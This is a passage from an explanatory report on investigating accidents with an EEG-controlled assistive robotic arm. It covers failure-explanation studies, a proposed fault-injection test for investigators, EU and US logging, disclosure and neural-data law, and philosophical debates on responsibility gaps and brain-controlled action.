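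The investigators' complaints are arguably more useful than their successes. According to Winfield and colleagues, the exoskeleton team found the data hard to understand and had no exoskeleton expert, though it interviewed the manufacturer's representative. The investigators wanted software that could plot each value over time or replay the recording as an animation.

The paper calls the zeros in the log unambiguous evidence of the power loss, but then recommends a regular "powered up and working" signal because zeros could equally mean that the recorder had failed. The suit sent its data to a laptop over Bluetooth, and a dropped connection might have looked similar. The investigators reached the right answer, but the data didn't quite justify their high confidence.

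In hindsight, they would have read the data before the interviews to ask more specific questions. They added that this is risky because a log is persuasive but covers only part of what happened. For the tea-cup accident, a reasonable compromise is to take the woman's account first, then read the trace, then talk to her again.

The staged accidents barely test the early part of an assistive robot's chain from intent to action. Only the exoskeleton accident involved a signal from the user's body, and the recorder did not capture it. In a 2022 article in The Next Web about a faulty bionic arm, members of the project asked whether the hand had misinterpreted its user, confused several signals or locked. The same questions arise in the tea-cup case.

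### People who diagnosed known failures

Larger studies have asked people to explain robot failures whose causes the researchers already knew. Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, recruited 70 non-experts online to watch a simulated robot try to carry an object, such as a milk carton, from a dining table to a kitchen counter. The robot failed for one of six reasons, such as the object being hidden or too far away.

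Each participant first diagnosed six failures without help, then twelve more either without help or with one of four kinds of explanation. The shortest kind gave only the action that had failed ("Robot could not find the object"). The longest also gave the last action that had worked and the reason for the failure, such as the object being hidden from view.

People who received the reason improved significantly more at naming the cause than people who received no explanation (p = 0.001) or only the failed action (p = 0.01). The longest explanations also helped with faults inside the robot, which the pictures didn't show.

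This is encouraging, but the researchers knew the cause when they wrote the useful explanations, and they included it. The study therefore mostly shows that people can use a correct diagnosis when they receive one. In a second study with 41 people, explanations written by a trained model helped about as much as the researchers' own. Ten versions of that model had produced exactly the right sentence 82% of the time on average, and Das and colleagues used the best version. Their scores don't separate out the cases where the explanation was wrong, which would be the most relevant to a robot that stored "cup above table".

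The user study in *I Can Tell What I am Doing* is closer to an investigator's work. In it, 24 people reviewed real failures of a home robot that was meant to put a cup in a sink. The researchers timed them as they typed answers about when and why each failure happened. Each person reviewed one failure with each of four displays: the video alone, the video with all the sensor data, selected key frames, and the key frames with RONAR's narration.

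Adding all the sensor data to the video did not make people more accurate. The narrated display gave the best results and took significantly less time than the video. A manufacturer that hands over every recorded topic may therefore pass any test that only checks whether the data is present, without helping anyone find the cause.

But a narration can only describe the moments that the software selects. In a separate test, RONAR's selection at one setting kept about 250 of 1,018 frames per recording on average and caught 74% of the failures. At a stricter setting, it kept 19 frames and caught 62%. An investigator who worked only from the selected frames would have missed the moment of failure in at least a quarter of cases, so she would need access to the full recording.

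In both studies, the robot's task was known and correct, so nobody had to consider that the robot might have misread the person, which is the main question about the tea cup.

### A test for the tea-cup robot

A sufficient test would be to plant faults at known stages and see whether people who didn't build the robot can find them. For safety, the testers use lukewarm water in the cup and a dummy's lap. A volunteer wears the electrodes, and an arrow on a screen shows her which movement to imagine, so the testers know her intent but the investigators don't. In every case, the gripper opens over the dummy's lap, and the volunteer tells the investigators that she wanted it to rotate.

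| Where the cause lies | What the testers do | What the investigator could find |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Add muscle noise to the EEG of a "rotate" until the decoder reads "release" | High-frequency activity at many electrodes |
| Decoder version | Load a decoder trained on somebody else | A fingerprint that doesn't match hers |
| Goal | Make "rotate" produce the goal "hand empty" | A correct command with the wrong goal |
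| Plan | Let the planner turn a cup by putting it down, with no surface required | A release in a plan for "rotate" |
| Camera | Shift the table's edge by 15 cm, so the planner thinks there is a surface | Joint positions that put the gripper over the lap |
| Gripper | Cut its power, so that it opens by itself | An opening with no order before it |
| Ordinary misreading | Use clean EEG of a "rotate" that her own decoder reads as "release" at 0.84 | Nothing unusual |
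| User | Use clean EEG of a "release" that the decoder reads correctly at 0.84 | Nothing unusual |

The camera case would mislead anyone who trusts the trace, because the planner, the stored state and the written reason would all match. Before giving an investigator any case, the team should also check directly that the trace is accurate, by comparing the recorded arm position with an outside measurement and the recorded command with the arrow.

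The last two cases would leave almost the same record, and the best answer to both is that the trace can't tell them apart. The scoring has to reward that answer. One way is to ask investigators for a probability for each possible cause, and to charge a penalty of

(1 − probability given to the true cause)²

Suppose an investigator has narrowed the cause down to these two. If she always gives 95% to the user, her penalty is 0.0025 when she is right and 0.90 when she is wrong, which averages about 0.45 across the two cases. If she gives 50% to each, her penalty is 0.25 in both cases. An investigator who habitually blames the user would therefore score worse than one who admits that she doesn't know.

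Each investigator should work with two formats, an ordinary timestamped log and a trace of the same events. Both should include the same EEG, images, joint positions, software versions and interview, because otherwise investigators might do better with the trace only because it contains more information. For each case, half the investigators should get the log and half the trace, so that an easy case doesn't favour one format. The testers should use fixed recordings because Webb, Jirotka and colleagues, in *Human-robot relationships and the development of responsible social robots*, expect a robot's data to differ even between runs of the same scenario, which would make separate live re-enactments for each investigator hard to compare.

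If 24 investigators each diagnosed eight cases, they would produce 96 diagnoses per format. That is just enough for an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 50% to 70% correct, if the diagnoses are independent. Diagnoses by the same person aren't quite independent, so a few more investigators would be safer. The group should include accident investigators as well as robot engineers, since the exoskeleton team's trouble with the data suggests that skill in one field doesn't replace skill in the other.

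The testers should record which stage each investigator names, how long she takes and how confident she is. *Explainable AI for System Failures* (2020) asked people to rate their confidence after each of twelve videos of a failing robot. If some cases combine two faults, the score also has to penalise wrong guesses. *Semantic-Based Explainable AI* (2021) scored its combined failures by recall, the share of true causes that a person names, so anyone who ticks every cause on the list gets full marks.

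Here is an invented result that shows why confidence needs a score of its own.

| | Ordinary log | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| Names the correct stage | 50% | 70% |
| Median time | 60 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Wrong, but at least 80% sure | 5% | 15% |

Suppose the trace makes investigators faster and more accurate but triples the share of confident mistakes. This could easily happen, because a chain of linked records looks like an explanation even when one of the links is false. The manufacturer's engineer might gladly accept that result, since she can test her diagnosis on another robot and try again if it fails. The woman with the tea cup would have more to lose, particularly if investigators wrongly blamed her in most of those confident mistakes.

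## What the law requires to be recorded, kept and disclosed

The records available to an investigator after an accident depend partly on what the law required the manufacturer to keep. No EU or US law discussed here expressly requires a manufacturer to record the intent that a robot decoded from its user. Most of the rules concern events such as faults, software updates or injuries, and several do not apply yet. Suppose the woman with the tea cup lives in an EU country.

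### When an assistive robot is high-risk

The EU's AI Act of 2024 attaches its logging duties to AI systems that count as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 6* gives two conditions for AI in a product such as a robot, and both have to hold:

- The AI is a safety component of a product that falls under certain EU product laws, or is such a product itself.
- The product needs a third-party conformity assessment, in which an independent body checks it before sale.

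A safety component is a part that is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or one whose failure would endanger them. GUARDIAN's monitor qualifies because it is meant to prevent harm. The EEG decoder is meant to carry out the user's wishes, but it probably qualifies too because its failure could endanger people. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) count drift and misclassifications that lead to hazardous control decisions as failures. Reading "rotate" as "release" over the user's lap would be such a failure. The European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products* treats lane assistance in cars the same way, since it may be meant for the driver's comfort but could steer the car into a collision.

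The Digital Omnibus on AI, published as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), wrote this into the Act itself. AI used only for non-safety aspects of user assistance, automation or convenience is not a safety component, but AI whose failure would endanger health and safety always is. A manufacturer therefore can't avoid the rules by calling the decoder a convenience feature.

The arm is more likely to fall outside the AI Act's high-risk category because it may not need a third-party assessment. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, an arm is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it to compensate for a disability. Manufacturers of most devices in class I, the lowest risk class, declare conformity themselves. Powered wheelchairs are usually in class I, and a wheelchair-mounted arm with an EEG cap might be too. If so, the arm is not high-risk and the AI Act's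 logging duties don't apply to it, even though a misread EEG signal could lead to someone being scalded. A system with implanted electrodes would need an independent assessment, so its decoder could well be high-risk.

If the manufacturer sells the arm as household equipment with no medical purpose, machinery law applies instead. The 2023 Machinery Regulation requires third-party assessment for machinery that relies on self-evolving machine-learning systems for a safety function. A learned monitor that decides when to stop the arm might be covered. A learned decoder that only chooses the command arguably isn't, and neither is a monitor like GUARDIAN's, which compares numbers with fixed limits. Household use makes no difference in itself, although the European Commission expects many smart home appliances to fail at least one of the two conditions.

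### What the AI Act requires of logs

If the arm is high-risk, the European Commission's *Article 12* requires it to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Better Regulation, a legal information service, reproduces the three purposes that the recorded events must serve:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or in which someone has substantially modified it
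- helping the manufacturer to monitor the product after sale
- helping whoever deploys the system to monitor its operation

Article 12 requires a level of traceability that suits the system's purpose, but it doesn't mention a posterior, a goal or a plan, so it can be read in two ways. One can argue that an EEG-controlled arm is untraceable without the decoder's output, and that the article therefore requires recording that output. The manufacturer could reply that recording "gripper opened, 14:02:08" is enough, because that is the event that reveals the risk.

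The Act lists minimum log contents for one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. These logs must include the time of each use, the reference database and the input data that led to a match. The Act has no such list for robots that act on brain signals.

The provider, usually the manufacturer, must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for the deployer, which might be a care company that runs the robot in its clients' homes. Other laws, particularly data-protection law, can change the period. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

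Each duty covers only logs that the responsible party controls. Springlex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* excludes people who use AI in a personal, non-professional activity from its definition of a deployer. If the woman owns the arm and its logs stay on a drive in her living room, she has no duty to keep them, and the manufacturer can argue that it doesn't control them. Storing the logs locally protects her privacy best, but it may leave nobody legally required to keep them.

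### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

The main change is a delay, which the EU attributes largely to late standards and slow preparations by national authorities. High-risk AI in products now has until August 2028 to comply, a year longer than under the original Act. The table also includes the two other laws with nearby dates.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus enters into force |
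| 9 December 2026 | Deadline for EU countries to adopt the new product liability rules |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation starts to apply |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify where product law can replace parts of the AI Act |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties start for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as biometric identification |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties start for AI in products, including medical devices; matching rules for machinery are due |

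A grace period extends the delay for some products. If a manufacturer lawfully sells one arm of a given type and model before 2 August 2028, it can keep selling identical arms after that date without meeting the high-risk requirements, unless the design changes significantly. The tea-cup decoder is retrained for each user, and it is unclear whether that could ever count as a design change. A manufacturer would presumably call it normal adjustment.

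The Omnibus also treats machinery differently from medical devices. It moves the Machinery Regulation to a part of the AI Act's Annex I where most of the Act no longer applies directly. The Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect certain articles of the Act, including Article 12 on logging and Article 19 on the provider's duty to keep logs. They don't have to reflect Article 26, so a care company that uses a medical robot could have to keep its logs for six months, while one that uses a machinery robot might not.

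EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, points out that the effect of the change will depend on exactly what those additions say. The Commission could also weaken the logging rules for medical robots, but only where medical-device law already gives equal or better protection. That would be hard to show for logs, because the Medical Device Regulation, unlike Article 12, has no general duty to record events.

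### The Machinery Regulation's own records

The Machinery Regulation has its own logging rules, which start earlier. The regulation applies across the EU from 20 January 2027, according to a guide by the software company Onix. The rules may also matter for medical robots, because medical devices that are also machinery must meet machinery requirements that are more specific than the medical device requirements.

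The requirements are in Annex III of the consolidated text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. Section 1.1.9 covers protection against corruption, meaning accidental or deliberate changes to software and data. The machine must identify the software it needs to operate safely and make that information easily accessible at all times. It must also collect evidence of any intervention in the software and any change to the software or its configuration, whether legitimate or not.

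For the tea-cup robot, this should cover the retraining of the decoder on 3 March and any change to the mixing weight or the entropy limit. An engineer could then check whether somebody had made the monitor less strict before the accident. The section doesn't expressly require the name of the person who made the change.

Section 1.2.1 sets two retention periods:

- The log of interventions and of the versions of safety software must cover five years after each upload.
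- For machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with some autonomy, the system must allow recording of data on the safety-related decisions of its software-based safety systems. These data must last one year after collection.

The one-year rule comes closer than anything else in these laws to requiring a record of decoded intent. If GUARDIAN's monitor counts as a safety system, then letting "release" through at 14:02:08 was a safety decision, and a complete record of the data behind it would probably include the decoder's four probabilities as well as the entropy. But the manufacturer could store only "entropy check passed", and it isn't clear that this would break the rule. The manufacturer could also argue that the decoder isn't self-evolving, because it changes only when a technician retrains it.

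The five-year rule covers a log of software versions but not copies of the software. The manufacturer could therefore keep the entry "decoder of 3 March" but delete the trained network, and nobody could replay the accident.

Both records exist "exclusively" to show a national authority, upon its reasoned request, that the machine complies with the annex. The woman, her doctor and an independent investigator can't request them under this rule. A manufacturer might even cite the word "exclusively" as a reason to refuse access.

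Some of the annex's other requirements apply to the accident more directly than the logging rules do. An object a machine is holding must not fall, even when the power fails, so a gripper that opens when it loses power is faulty whatever the woman intended. If one control device can trigger several actions, the machine has to display the chosen action clearly and ask for confirmation where necessary. An EEG cap with four commands is arguably such a device, and showing the chosen action on a screen for half a second would be a poor way to comply.

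Only Section 1.1.6 explicitly requires a reason. Where relevant, self-evolving machines with some autonomy must tell operators what they are going to do "and why", in a form operators can understand. The robot could therefore have to announce that it will open the gripper because it has read "release". The section requires this announcement before the movement but doesn't require anyone to keep it. It also doesn't specify how a manufacturer should show that the announced reason is the real one.

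### Reporting the injury

If the arm is a medical device, Article 87 of the Medical Device Regulation requires the manufacturer to report serious incidents to the national authority, whatever the device's class. The manufacturer must report within 15 days of learning of the incident, within 10 days for a death or an unanticipated serious deterioration in someone's health, and within 2 days for a serious threat to public health. A scald that puts the woman in hospital would probably fall under the 10-day limit.

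Incidents also include use errors caused by a device's ergonomic features. If she imagined the wrong hand because the four commands are easy to confuse or the screen gave her too little time, the manufacturer might still have to report the accident.

The manufacturer then has to investigate. Until it informs the authority, it may not do anything to the device that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Updating the decoder overnight or resetting the recorder could breach that rule. The final report has to include the manufacturer's findings, so a regulator can expect it to explain the cause, but the rules don't specify which records should support that explanation.

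In the United States, Food and Drug Administration rules (21 CFR Part 803) give manufacturers 30 calendar days to report a death or serious injury that their device may have caused or contributed to. They have the same time to report a malfunction that would probably cause death or serious injury if it happened again. The limit is 5 working days if the manufacturer has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. Hospitals and nursing homes have their own reporting duties. Private households don't, but people at home can file voluntary reports.

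In either system, the manufacturer needs the trace to determine whether other users are in danger. A faulty power connector could affect every arm the manufacturer has sold, while a badly retrained decoder may affect only hers.

### Claiming compensation

The 2024 Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and covers software as well as hardware. The injured person still has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage, but two groups of rules make this easier.

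The first group concerns disclosure. If the woman presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence it has, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court can also require the manufacturer to present that evidence in an easily accessible and understandable way, if the cost is proportionate. For example, the manufacturer might have to present 100 decoder readings a second in a form her lawyer can understand. The manufacturer can also request evidence from her, which could include recordings on her own drive.

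The second group consists of presumptions that the manufacturer has to rebut. A court must presume a defect if:

- the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence
- the product breaks mandatory safety requirements that were meant to protect against the damage
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use

If technical complexity still makes it excessively difficult for the claimant to prove the defect, the causal link or both, the court must presume what she cannot prove, provided she shows that it is likely.

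A gripper that opens when its power fails looks like an obvious malfunction, but one that opens because the decoder read "release" does not, since every component did what the software told it to. In that second case, the claimant would more likely rely on the rule about technical complexity, and the 53% accuracy of EEGNet's confident readings would help her more than the record of the accident.

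The directive's preamble adds that a product counts as breaking safety requirements if it lacks the legally required means of logging its operation. This gives manufacturers a strong financial reason to include a recorder, but not to record more than the required minimum.

She generally has three years to sue, counted from when she knew or should have known about the damage, the defect and the responsible company, but the AI Act's minimum for keeping logs is six months. If the manufacturer deletes its logs after six months and she sues two years later, the evidence is no longer at its disposal, and it can argue that it hasn't failed to disclose anything. She or her lawyer should therefore ask for the trace in writing within days of the accident.

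### Standards that could fill in the details

Technical standards could settle much of what the laws leave open. *prEN 18229-1* is a draft European standard written to support the AI Act. The contents page in iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* lists sections on choosing which events to log, reassessing that choice over time, events that help to analyse hazardous situations, storing and protecting logs, and privacy. DIN, the German standards body, has a contents page apparently for the same draft, which lists a table of "traceability levels" and another of events to log. For machinery, iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery* (2026) describes another draft, *prEN 50742*, on protection against corruption, including the tracing log and the collection of evidence.

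ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on AI system logging that reached the formal draft stage in 2025. It covers the capabilities, requirements and information model for logging events in AI systems, alongside a risk management process. A common information model would help an investigator combine logs from a wheelchair and a robotic arm made by different companies. But the standard covers AI systems in general, so someone would still have to define the log entries for a decoded intent.

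IEEE 7001-2021, on the transparency of autonomous systems, goes furthest towards reasons. It has a scale from 0 to 5 for each of several groups, including users and incident investigators. For users, the levels run roughly as follows:

1. The user gets information about how the system works in general.
2. She also gets interactive training material.
3. She can ask the system why it just did something and get a brief, immediate answer.
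4. She can ask what it would do in a given situation.
5. The system explains its behaviour continuously and adapts the explanation to her.

The higher levels of the scale for investigators require a recorder that stores the system's decisions and the reasons for them. The standard is voluntary, and a manufacturer can choose a low level. A robot could also reach level 3 even if nobody has tested the reasons it records.

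### The tea-cup record under each rule

The table compares a hypothetical full trace, from the EEG to the gripper, with the minimum that each rule seems to require.

| Rule | Least that it seems to require for the tea cup | Events or reasons? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | The gripper opening and other signs of risk, for six months | Events |
| Machinery Regulation, 1.1.9 | The decoder's retraining and any change to the monitor's limits | Events |
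| Machinery Regulation, 1.2.1 | The software versions for five years; data on the monitor's decision for one year | Events and data behind safety decisions |
| Machinery Regulation, 1.1.6 | A message before the movement that the gripper will open, and why | Reasons, but no record of them |
| Medical-device reporting | A report of the scald and the findings about its cause | An event and its cause, worked out afterwards |
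| Product Liability Directive | Relevant evidence that the manufacturer still has | Neither in particular |
| IEEE 7001, top levels | The robot's decisions and its reasons | Both, but voluntary |

The full trace would meet the recording duties in every row if somebody kept it long enough. A much smaller record could arguably meet all the compulsory duties too. It would contain the gripper opening, the software versions and a passed safety check, but not the EEG, the other three probabilities, the goal or the plan. An investigator with that record couldn't tell whether the system had misread the command or had read it correctly but applied it to the wrong goal.

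### Brain signals and home video

A more detailed record intrudes further on the user's privacy. EEG may reveal epilepsy or drowsiness as well as commands, and a camera on the arm films the user's home, body, carers and visitors. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives special protection to data concerning health, though it doesn't mention neural data. EEG that a disabled person uses to control an assistive robot probably counts as health data, and video that shows the person receiving care may too.

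The GDPR also requires data minimisation, which means that a company may keep only what it needs for a stated purpose, and for no longer than necessary. "It might be useful after an accident" is a weak reason to keep a year of unfiltered EEG. A better arrangement would treat the parts of the trace differently:

- The robot keeps the posterior, checks, goals, plans and software versions for months.
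- It overwrites the unfiltered EEG and video after a day or so.
- After an accident, or when somebody flags one, it locks the minutes before and after.
- The manufacturer gets the locked recording only with her permission or a court order.

This would give an investigator most of what they need, if somebody flags the accident in time. The AI Act allows this compromise because data-protection law can override its six-month minimum.

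The woman has a right to a copy of her personal data, normally within a month. This right covers more than the raw signal, because the EU's Court of Justice has held that opinions and assessments about a person can be her personal data. The entry "release, 0.84" is an assessment of what she wanted, so she has a strong claim to a copy of it. The company may have to blur visitors in her copy of the video.

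She also has a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. The court held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that this means explaining the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data. That case was about a credit check, and the right covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. A court might accept that scalding someone is significant, but it could easily doubt that opening a gripper is the kind of decision the rule covers. The AI Act also gives a right to an explanation, but only for certain systems listed in its Annex III, which normally don't include assistive arms.

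The EU's Data Act has applied since September 2025 and gives users access to the data that their connected products generate. It is useful for obtaining joint positions, motor currents and error codes, which may not count as personal data if several people in a care home share the arm. But its preamble excludes information that a company infers from the data with complex proprietary algorithms. A manufacturer could hand over the EEG under the Data Act and withhold the decoder's output, so the woman should rely on the GDPR to get that output.

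Several US states have laws that name neural data, and their definitions lead to different results for the same EEG cap:

| State | In force since | Does it cover EEG that controls a robot? |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado | August 2024 | Probably not, because the data must be for identification |
| California | January 2025 | Yes; it covers measurements of the central and peripheral nervous system |
| Montana | October 2025 | Probably, under rules on neurotechnology data |
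| Connecticut | July 2026 | Yes, but only for the central nervous system |

These laws also have thresholds and exemptions that leave out, for instance, small companies or some medical records. California excludes information inferred from nonneural sources, so an intent that a robot infers from gaze isn't neural data there, even if the same intent decoded from neural signals would be. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information it yields. In 2023 its Supreme Court ordered the headset maker Emotiv to delete the brain data of a former senator, Guido Girardi. None of these laws requires a company to keep neural data for accident investigators.

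### When only the manufacturer has the record

All of these rights are weaker if only the manufacturer knows what its robot recorded. A dispute over a car crash illustrates the problem. In April 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot ran into a parked vehicle in Florida, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. Within minutes, the car sent a detailed record of the crash to Tesla's servers and then deleted its own copy. When the victims' lawyers asked for the record, Tesla said it couldn't find the data.

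An expert for the victims' side later recovered the data from the car's computer, along with signs that Tesla had received it. Tesla denied deliberately hiding anything. In August 2025, a federal jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* found the company one-third responsible for the crash and ordered it to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages.

The victims' lawyers had two advantages that the woman with the tea cup might lack. First, the car still existed and the deleted file was recoverable. If her robot streams its logs to the manufacturer and keeps nothing, or if a technician takes the arm away for repair, there may be nothing left to recover. Second, the lawyers had the money for a forensic expert, which only a large claim would justify, and damages for a scald are far lower than for a death.

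The disclosure rules help only if the court believes that the evidence exists. The tea-cup robot sends fingerprints of its log to her phone. If the phone holds one for each minute around the accident, the manufacturer can't credibly claim that the recorder was off or present an altered log as the original.

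## What a trace can and cannot settle about responsibility

Suppose the fingerprints on the woman's phone match the manufacturer's log, so an investigator has the complete, unaltered trace of the tea-cup accident. Her family, the care company and the manufacturer can still disagree about who was responsible for the scald, partly because they may mean different things by "responsible".

### Four meanings of "responsible"

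| Meaning | Question about the scald | What the trace supplies | What has to come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | What made the tea spill? | The chain from the EEG to the gripper | Whatever no sensor recorded, such as what she imagined |
| Answerability | Who has to explain their part in it? | What each program did, and in which version | Who chose those programs, and whom they owe an explanation |
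| Blame | Did anyone do wrong without a good excuse? | Some of what people knew or controlled | What they ought to have done |
| Liability | Who has to pay or face punishment? | Evidence | The law |

A person can be responsible in one sense and not in another. If a connector failed after passing every reasonable test, its supplier helped cause the accident but is not to blame, and the manufacturer may have to pay anyway. The technician who retrained the decoder on 3 March should be able to explain what she did, even if she did it perfectly. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) point out that although people hardly want to be blamed, they can want to be answerable, because giving reasons helps them make sense of their own actions.

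The trace is most useful for identifying which stage failed. Suppose it shows that the arm had loaded another user's decoder. Several parties could have prevented this. The technician could have checked the file, the manufacturer could have made the software reject a decoder trained on someone else's data, and the care company could have tested the arm that morning. Which of them had a duty to do so depends on contracts, training manuals, technical standards and a court's view of reasonable care.

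A definition from computer security makes this dependence explicit. *Automated Verification of Accountability in Security Protocols* (Künnemann, Esiyok and Backes, 2018) calls a protocol accountable if it can identify all misbehaving parties, meaning those whose departures from the protocol cause a security violation. In the tea-cup accident, no program broke the rules, so under this definition no party misbehaved. The fault may lie in the rules, which allow a gripper to open over someone's lap on the basis of a reading that is right about half the time.

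*Outlining Traceability* (2021) extends traceability beyond a record of what a system did to how and why people created it, and connects both to the goals of governance. For the tea cup, that would include who set the entropy limit at 0.75, which test results they had seen, and why "release" doesn't require a surface underneath. A pre-sale test report containing the 53% figure could be better evidence of blame than the whole log of the accident.

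Some official definitions of traceability seem to require that a trace include reasons. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) quotes one under which each element of a software product "establishes its reason for existing", and another, from a US security guideline, under which an action can be traced to the entity on whose behalf the system took it. The paper argues that the recorded material is not enough to determine whether these requirements have been met. The second definition also causes a problem for an assistive robot. The arm is supposed to do everything on the woman's behalf, so an entry that followed the guideline's wording would trace the release to her whether or not she wanted it.

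### When everyone can see and nobody has to answer

*Seeing without knowing* (2018) criticises the assumption that being able to see a system means being able to understand and govern it. If the manufacturer put every trace on a public website, the woman's family could download 100 decoder readings a second, but nobody at the company would have to explain the entropy limit to them.

Under the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of public accountability, which Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite, an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A trace helps the forum ask better questions and makes false answers riskier, but it can't create the forum or oblige the actor to appear before it.

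Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also argue that an explainable system is neither sufficient nor necessary for holding people responsible. It isn't sufficient because experts may only be able to explain an accident long afterwards, even though nobody could have foreseen it in time to act. It isn't necessary because a manager who knowingly puts an unpredictable car on the road can be to blame for that decision, even if nobody ever works out why the car crashed.

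The same reasoning would apply to an arm whose recorder had failed. If the manufacturer knew how often the decoder was wrong and still marketed the arm for hot drinks, the family could blame the manufacturer for that without knowing what happened at 14:02:08. They would have a harder time showing that the decoder's errors contributed to this scald.

### Does a learning machine leave nobody to blame?

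Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines can leave nobody responsible for a harm. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can predict and control it.
2. Nobody can do so adequately for a machine that learns from its surroundings.
3. Some of the harm such machines cause is therefore nobody's responsibility.
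4. Society has to stop using them, which Matthias considers unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't bridge.

The second step is weaker for the tea-cup decoder than it looks. Anyone who had seen the calibration table could have predicted that about 47 in every 100 readings at that confidence would be wrong, even though nobody could have predicted that this particular reading would be, if it was wrong. The manufacturer also had full control over whether such readings could open the gripper. Matthias's argument is more convincing for a robot that retrains itself every night, or one whose errors nobody could have measured in advance.

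Some philosophers accept that responsibility gaps exist but deny that they are a problem. According to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, Simpson and Müller compare learning machines to bridges, which sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions. Society accepts such collapses if the risk is as low as technically feasible and nobody bears an unfair share of it. Königs also thinks we needn't be too concerned about responsibility gaps when they occur.

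Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that the bridge comparison assumes people already know what reasonable care means for a learning system, which is the point in dispute. They also worry that engineers would end up setting the standard by which others judge them. Both points apply to the arm. Its makers might sincerely consider 53% good for EEG, while a user who drinks hot tea would consider it terrible.

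*Responsibility gaps and technology* attributes the problem to how people think about responsibility, not to any advanced technology. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree in part, since large organisations can also cause harm for which no individual is clearly to blame. But they think AI makes this worse, and they divide the responsibility gap into four kinds. The table applies their division to the tea cup.

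| Gap | What it would mean here | Would a better trace narrow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Nobody can fairly be blamed | Partly. It shows who did what, but can't give anyone foresight or control they lacked |
| Moral accountability | The people involved can't explain their part | Yes, if it includes design decisions and they can read it |
| Public accountability | A public health service that supplied the arm can't justify its choice to citizens | Partly, if the service can get the trace from the manufacturer |
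| Active responsibility | Engineers don't recognise their duty to prevent harm, or don't act on it | Hardly, unless somebody reads traces before there is an accident |

The culpability row changes over time. After the first scald, the manufacturer might argue that nobody expected the robot to release something over a lap. That excuse no longer works if the manufacturer's own traces from other homes show ten similar releases onto blankets and floors. Collecting traces therefore makes a company easier to blame later, which is a good reason to collect them but may also make the company reluctant to examine them.

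*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes replacing the single idea of a responsibility gap with two, epistemic responsibility gaps and control misalignments. Judging by their names, the first would be a case in which somebody is responsible but others can't find out who, and the second a case in which the person who ought to have had control didn't have it. A trace could completely close the first kind of gap. But if the woman had no working way to stop the gripper, even a perfect trace would only document the misalignment.

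Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's "tracing" condition is more useful for that problem than another log. It requires that, for each relevant action of the system, at least one identifiable person understands what the system can and can't do and knows that others may rightly hold her to account for what it does. A manufacturer could check this before selling the arm by writing a responsible person's name beside each threshold, goal rule and planning action. If nobody accepts responsibility for "release needs no surface", the check has exposed the fault early enough to correct it before sale.

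### Was the release her act?

*When Thinking is Doing* (Rainey, Maslen and Savulescu, 2020) compares two invented men. Sam punches someone in an argument and claims he didn't mean to. Hardly anyone would believe him, because people normally have good control of their arms. Bob throws the same punch with a robotic arm that he controls by vividly imagining movements. His denial is harder to dismiss, since he may have pictured the punch without deciding to throw it, or the device may have misread him.

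*Brain-Computer Interface tool use and the Contemplation Conundrum* asks whether every movement made through a brain-computer interface is the user's intentional action. It draws on two conditions from the philosopher Alfred Mele. The intention has to represent the movement accurately, and the person has to have control over how it is carried out. With these conditions, the possible histories of the tea cup come out differently:

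- She wanted to release the cup and imagined moving her right hand. Her intention matches the movement, so this is the best case for calling the release her act, although she may have been wrong about what was underneath.
- She wanted to rotate the gripper but imagined her right hand by mistake. The decoder read her correctly, and the release was a slip, like pressing the wrong pedal in a car.
- She wanted to rotate the gripper and imagined moving her tongue, but the decoder read "release". She tried to do one thing and the machine did another.
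- She was remembering how she used to hold a cup and gave no command. Her brain activity set off the arm, but she wasn't trying to do anything with it.

The trace could contain "release, 0.84" in every one of these cases.

Rainey and colleagues explain that someone can vividly imagine throwing a ball without throwing it, because something more has to happen before the muscles move. A brain-controlled arm may respond to the imagining alone, so a passing thought could move it. They describe a similar risk with speech devices, which might say aloud what a user was only thinking. Even a perfectly trained user has limited control, because nobody knows exactly what the extra step between imagining and moving looks like in the brain. NeuroCommitSSM's commit score is meant to detect that step, but it still gives some false commits at rest.

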